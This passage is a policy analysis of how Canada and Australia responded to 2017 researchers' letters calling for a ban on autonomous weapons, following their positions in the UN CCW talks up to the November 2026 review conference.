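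The weakness in this reasoning is that "appropriate" still had no agreed meaning. The submission did explain "involvement", which it said covers both human judgement and human control. That brought Canada closer to the letter than the 2017 sentence had. But it left the amount of judgement and control to future talks, in which states "could agree on where the line should be drawn". Until they do, a government can decide for itself that its new drone is on the lawful side. States would need a new agreement to fix the line, and the lack of one seems to be the sort of gap that the submission could not identify.

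The measures that the Canadian government offered to support were modest:

- a prohibition on weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the law of armed conflict
- an appropriate level of human involvement in the rest
- national policies and procedures that keep up with new technology
- voluntary exchanges of information about how states review new weapons for legality

The first two would restate existing law as Canada understood it, the third would leave each state to supervise itself, and the fourth was optional. Canada went further on bias, which it called a primary concern in the submission. It warned that flaws in programming could increase the danger to women and children in conflict zones, a worry that Indigenous and civil society groups had raised with the government. Canada did not rule out a binding agreement, and it had voted for the General Assembly resolution that asked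 for states' views.

### The defence department's rule on lethal force

Canada's rules for its own forces are stricter than its diplomacy suggests. The defence department's AI strategy allows minimal human involvement in low-risk uses, but says that "applications involving lethal force must always retain the human in the loop". In military usage, a person in the loop must act before the weapon fires, while a person "on the loop" watches and can intervene. Under that definition, the strategy would forbid the drone attack on the truck, which the 2017 sentence arguably allowed. A department spokesperson told Reevely that human involvement lets someone question biased data and means a decision-maker can be held accountable.

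This was the closest the government came to adopting the letter's standard, although it applies only to Canada. It does not specify how much the person in the loop must know or how long they must have to decide. A department can also revise a strategy without asking Parliament. Martin looked for firmer limits and concluded that Canada had avoided "any meaningful domestic constraints" on military AI and autonomous weapons. Reevely, by contrast, wrote that Canada had effectively ruled out such weapons for itself. Both descriptions are defensible, because the rule is clear but nothing obliges a future government to keep it.

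Pressure on the rule is growing along with the defence budget. In June 2025, NATO members agreed to raise defence and security spending to five per cent of GDP by 2035, which could bring Canada's spending to more than $100 billion a year. That September, the public policy student Nishtha Gupta proposed in Policy Options that Canada publicly pledge never to let an AI-assisted weapon choose and attack people "without a human decision". When Reevely asked Cohere, a Toronto AI company seeking defence work, whether its contracts would keep its tools out of autonomous weapons, a spokesperson did not answer directly.

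Parliament paid the subject little attention. In remarks published at openparliament.ca, one speaker complained that an update to Canada's defence policy used terms such as "AI" with little detail. The speaker also said Canada's position on working with allies that might deploy autonomous weapons needed "more precise articulation". The Commons industry committee finished a study of AI in June 2026. According to Giuliani, autonomous weapons came up only once in its hearings, when Bengio testified. Bengio was still recommending regulation and international cooperation nearly nine years after he wrote to Trudeau.

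### The rolling text

The Geneva talks had meanwhile produced a draft on which Canada would have to take a position. In 2023 the CCW's members told the expert group to write "a set of elements of an instrument". The draft became known as the rolling text because the group kept revising it. The December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. It leaves open whether the eventual instrument will be binding and treats every agreed passage as provisional until states agree on the whole.

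The draft would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the design and use of others. States were also converging on a standard for the human role, which *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) calls "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Both closely resemble Canada's 2024 submission, in which Canada defined human involvement as judgement plus control and welcomed a mixture of prohibition and regulation. Martin considers the draft substantively aligned with Canada's stated positions.

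Brazil delivered that statement on behalf of 42 states, which declared the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Four more had joined by 12 November 2025. Canada is not on the list of supporters in Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, published by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The list includes 17 NATO members, among them France, Germany and Italy, which also belong to the G7. In 2017 Canada could have been the first country in either organisation to call for a ban. Eight years later it had not joined this milder appeal, which did not commit its supporters to a binding treaty. Britain did not join either, although Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* points out that it had repeatedly called the CCW its preferred forum.

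The number of supporting states passed 70 during the expert group's session of 2–6 March 2026, after a group of African countries joined. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, also reports that the United States refused to accept the term "human control" that week and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". A text acceptable to the United States would therefore have left out half of Canada's own definition. Canada's defence department joined SIPRI in inviting delegates to a briefing on a related subject, buying military AI responsibly. The briefing covered a report that, according to SIPRI (2026), examined how states were changing their procurement to adopt military AI, including autonomous weapons, faster.

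In July 2026 Martin was still urging Canada to support negotiations on the rolling text, which suggests that it had not yet joined the 70. He called its approach "studied ambiguity". Canada had expressed support for a ban on fully autonomous weapons while avoiding concrete support for negotiating new binding obligations. He thought this approach was understandable but no longer useful, because the expert group's mandate would expire in November.

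### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what would follow. Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that states begin negotiating rules. Canada was not one of the seven. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but it is unclear whether Canada was among them.

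Participants also disagreed about how long any negotiation should last. The Red Cross and campaign groups wanted one year, and the United States proposed five, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Global leaders struggle on whether to regulate ‘killer robots’ at UN conference* (2026). Russia did the most to slow the talks. France and some others sought a compromise combining binding and voluntary measures, which might have suited Canada, given its doubts about a treaty.

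The conference overran into Saturday 21 November and ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Delegates can keep working on a text, but they have no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. It also quotes Stop Killer Robots, which complained of a "watered-down mandate".

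The CCW decides by consensus, so Canada must at least have refrained from objecting to this outcome. Its consent is poor evidence of what it preferred, because the states that had wanted a treaty and those that had resisted one did not object either. The compromise also allows Canada to put off until 2028 a choice between the United States and the European allies that were ready to negotiate.

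## The parallel Australian letter and the Australian government's answer

On 2 November 2017, the same day as the Canadian letter, 122 researchers in Australia made the same request of their prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull. *An International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2017) asked him to make Australia "the 20th country in the world" to take a stand against weaponising AI. The Canadian letter asked Trudeau to make Canada the 20th.

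Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, organised the letter. According to his article in The Conversation, the signatories included a dozen or so deans and heads of schools and dozens of professors. As in Canada, some signatories depended on the government they were lobbying. Five gave their affiliation as Data61, the data-science arm of the federal science agency, and the letter applauds Turnbull for investing in AI through Data61.

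Kerr's objection applied however well the weapons worked. Walsh, by contrast, wrote that he worried most about "stupid AI", meaning machines that would make life-and-death decisions before they could do so correctly. As the machines improved, he expected the danger to become one of mass destruction, because a single programmer could control an army. The text shared by the two letters supports both views, since it draws a moral line and then warns about the scale and speed of future wars.

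### How the two releases fitted together

UNSW announced that the two letters came out simultaneously. The Guardian published Sample's *Ban killer robots, experts urge Australian and Canadian leaders* (2017) at 16.00 GMT (late morning in Ottawa and 3 a.m. on Tuesday in Sydney) on Monday 6 November, the date of the University of Ottawa announcement. Turnbull's office may have had a few days' notice, because The Armidale Express reported that the researchers had sent the letter the week before.

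It is unclear who wrote the first draft, but both organisers seem to have contributed. Kerr had used the phrase "moral line" in 2014. The warning about wars at "timescales faster than humans can comprehend" came almost word for word from the company founders' letter of August 2017, which Walsh had helped to organise. Kerr and Walsh may also have meant their text as a template. Mines Action Canada told the UN expert group in November 2017 that more national letters were "in the works".

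Journalists confused the two campaigns. The Independent quoted Walsh as saying that delegating life-or-death decisions to machines "crosses a fundamental moral line", and Futurism's *Australian and Canadian AI Experts Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban* repeated the attribution. The media kit that Kerr and colleagues issued attributes the same words to Kerr. The kit is almost certainly right, because Kerr had been using the phrase for three years, and in The Independent's version Walsh, who was in Sydney, says that "the Canadian AI research community is clear". The newspaper probably merged two press packs, so the shared quotation is not evidence that the organisers agreed on a joint statement.

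### What the Australians changed

Both requests and most of the paragraphs match. The main differences are these:

| Part of the letter | To Trudeau | To Turnbull |
|---|---|---|
| Past moral leadership | The Ottawa Treaty on landmines | Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons |
| Human rights | No mention | Australia's election to the UN Human Rights Council, and a quotation from Christof Heyns |
| Names at the end | Five authors, with the other signatories on a web page | All 122 signatories in alphabetical order |
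| Copies | Four ministers and the chief science adviser | None listed |

The landmine treaty was a Canadian achievement, so the Australians needed a precedent of their own. As Human Rights Watch (2024) points out, Australia had not taken part in negotiating the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which other states had concluded only that July. The researchers carefully chose to praise Australia's work on "non-proliferation", which let them compliment the government without mentioning its absence from those talks. Walsh was less tactful in The Conversation, where he cited the new nuclear treaty as an example to follow.

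Non-proliferation is a poor model for a ban, though. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers and bars the other parties from having nuclear weapons, whereas the researchers wanted every state to give up autonomous weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention would have been a closer model, and Human Rights Watch credits Australia with helping to bring it about.

Australia had won its seat on the Human Rights Council the previous month, so the reference gave Turnbull a reason to act that was tied to a role his government had just sought. Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, had been the first to ask the Council to take up the subject, in 2013, arguing that machines "lack morality and mortality". The argument suited a government that wanted to be taken seriously on human rights. It was less likely to persuade the defence department, and the Council does not negotiate weapons treaties.

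Listing the signatories alphabetically also made sense for Australia. None was as famous as Hinton or Bengio, but they came from universities in every state, which made it hard to dismiss the letter as the project of one laboratory. Walsh is listed 104th. However, an adviser in Turnbull's office could not tell from the letter whom to call. The letter also does not name the foreign and defence ministers, whose departments would have to defend any new position in Geneva.

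### The government's answer in 2017 and 2018

Turnbull does not seem to have published a reply. The Armidale Express asked his office for comment and asked the defence department about the regulation of autonomous weapons, but neither responded.

The government stated its position on 13 November, a week after the release, when the UN expert group opened in Geneva. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2017) lists Australia among that day's speakers. The Australian delegation considered "a sweeping prohibition of autonomous weapons systems to be premature", according to the Australian Mission in Geneva's *LAWS GGE 13-17 November 2017* (2017).

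The delegation nevertheless shared many of the researchers' fears. It repeated the claim that these weapons would be a third revolution in warfare, and said that systems able to kill on their own might be "closer than many of us had imagined". It also warned that cheap autonomous weapons could spread to armed groups because they need no traceable materials, which was the main argument of the 2015 open letter. Researchers had been making these points in public for more than two years, so the overlap does not show that anyone in Canberra had read the letter to Turnbull.

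The disagreement was about the remedy. States had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons or on how international law applied, and the Australian delegation saw potential value in autonomy for armed forces. It preferred to rely on the weapons reviews that Article 36 already requires. It admitted that machine learning would make these reviews more complex, as Mines Action Canada argued at the same meeting, but did not explain how reviewers would handle the added complexity.

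Walsh had gone to Geneva at Human Rights Watch's invitation. As the meeting closed on 17 November, he said he was "quite confident that we will ban these weapons" and wondered only whether people would have to die first, according to Common Dreams' *These Will Be Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2017).

Australia again called a ban premature the following week, at the annual meeting of the treaty's parties. The Australian Mission in Geneva's *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 22-24 November 2017* (2017) adds a new argument, that it is a "logical impossibility" for uncontrolled or unpredictable systems to have any military use or pass a weapons review.

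This claim is too strong. Landmines are uncontrolled and unpredictable, yet armies found them useful for decades. If the claim were true, Australia would also lose nothing by banning uncontrolled weapons. The missing definition was a better reason for the government to be cautious, because a loosely worded ban might also cover weapons it considered well controlled.

A year later, the delegation set out its reasons more fully. In the Australian Mission in Geneva's *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2018), dated 21 November, it gave these grounds for calling a ban "premature at this stage":

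- States still had no agreed definition or common understanding of the weapons.
- They did not broadly understand the technology or how armed forces might use it.
- They disagreed about whether such weapons existed or ever would.

The delegation also said autonomous technology could help avoid civilian casualties, and it wanted the expert group to spend more time on that in 2019.

The doubt about whether the weapons existed is an odd reason to reject a ban meant to be pre-emptive. It is also hard to reconcile with the delegation's remark a year earlier that the weapons might be closer than people had imagined.

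### From "premature" to "not yet ripe"

In March 2019 the government offered an alternative to the campaigners' standard of meaningful human control. It proposed spreading human control across a weapon's whole life, from design, testing and legal review to training and the orders of the commander who uses it. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* records a working paper on "Australia's System of Control", and Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) analyses the idea as a way to connect broad principles with military practice.

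Like Canada's 2017 policy, the Australian approach could let a well-tested drone destroy a truck that nobody had looked at, which the letter's standard would rule out. The approach catches faults long before a battle, when there is time to fix them, but even careful testing cannot show whether the people beside a particular truck are soldiers.

In August 2021 the Australian defence department, answering questions from Labor MP Josh Wilson, said it was premature to ban autonomous weapons or "otherwise agree on a new legal framework". This refusal was firmer than the earlier one because it extended to any new law, including rules much milder than a ban. *Australia's Position on Autonomous Weapons Inadequate; Time for Clearer Policy* (McNabb, 2021) quotes the reply and disputes it on behalf of campaigners. That November, another Labor MP, Maria Vamvakinou, called in parliament for a binding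 international ban.

Australian policy changed little after Labor won the May 2022 election. In 2023 Australia told the UN General Assembly that "the time is not yet ripe" to negotiate a binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch, and it supported voluntary measures such as a US declaration on responsible military use of AI. Like Canada, it voted for that year's General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, but the resolution did not commit states to a treaty.

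Opinio Juris noted in April 2024 that Australia had not yet published principles for responsible military AI. In evidence in the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*, the Law and Future of War Research Group called the defence department's management of AI "confused and convoluted" and asked for more openness about who was responsible for it.

By 2025 Australia was mainly defending the CCW forum in Geneva. On 12 May it spoke for 21 countries, including Canada, at UN consultations in New York. In the Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the group argued that a process outside the CCW's expert group "would take us backwards rather than forwards". That November, Australia (2025) complained in a working paper that "obstructionist tactics" had cut the CCW's annual meeting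 to one day. It remained convinced that the CCW could deal with new weapons technologies and did not ask for a ban or a new treaty.

On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible agreement, including the need for "control and human judgement", so Australia must at least have accepted it. Several states complained that passages on predictability and traceability had been dropped to reach consensus. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes a session the following week in which states discussed what to do next. New Zealand asked for a mandate to negotiate and said it still favoured a binding treaty. Neither Australia nor Canada spoke in that session, although either may have set out its position in the previous day's general debate.

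It is unclear what Australia argued for at the November 2026 review conference. Australia was not among the seven states that ABC News lists as proposing negotiations beforehand, and it did not block the agreement to keep talking until 2028.

### Comparing Australia with Canada

Neither government announced support for a ban in November 2017. This is fairly good evidence that a letter of this kind, even one signed by Hinton and Bengio, could not change policy within two weeks, but it is much weaker evidence about slower effects.

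The two countries diverged in December 2019, when Trudeau instructed his foreign minister to work towards a ban. Australia's government made no comparable commitment. But their diplomacy differed much less. SBS reported on a 2020 survey of 97 countries' positions that listed 30 as calling for a ban, and Canada was still not among them. In 2022 both countries joined the United States in proposing voluntary principles. In May 2025 Canada joined the statement Australia delivered, which opposed the kind of move outside the CCW that had produced the Ottawa Treaty.

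It would be easy to credit the 2019 instruction to the Canadian letter's more famous authors. The comparison cannot support that, because both prime ministers received a letter. Something else must have separated the two countries, or must have made much the same letter more effective in one of them, and there are several candidates:

- **The recipient.** Turnbull lost office in August 2018, while Trudeau was still prime minister when he issued the instruction.
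- **The purpose of AI funding.** Canada's AI strategy was economic policy. Australia had announced a A$50 million programme of research into military AI in July 2017, less than four months before the letter.
- **Alliances.** Canada works with the United States through NATO and NORAD. Australia relies on it in the Indo-Pacific and in 2021 joined AUKUS, a pact with Washington and London that also covers AI. AUKUS came too late to explain the split in 2019, but it may have made Australia less willing to follow Canada.
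- **Treaty traditions.** Canada had led the campaign against landmines, so a Canadian minister could present a new ban as a return to form. That did not make Canada generally keener on bans, as it also stayed away from the nuclear negotiations in 2017.

Two cases are too few to separate these influences. A better test would include a similar country whose researchers had not written to their government, though its politics would still differ in other ways. New Zealand, whose prime minister received neither letter, came closer to the researchers' position than Canada or Australia did. But its scientists and campaigners may have lobbied by other means, so this comparison doesn't isolate the letters' effect either.
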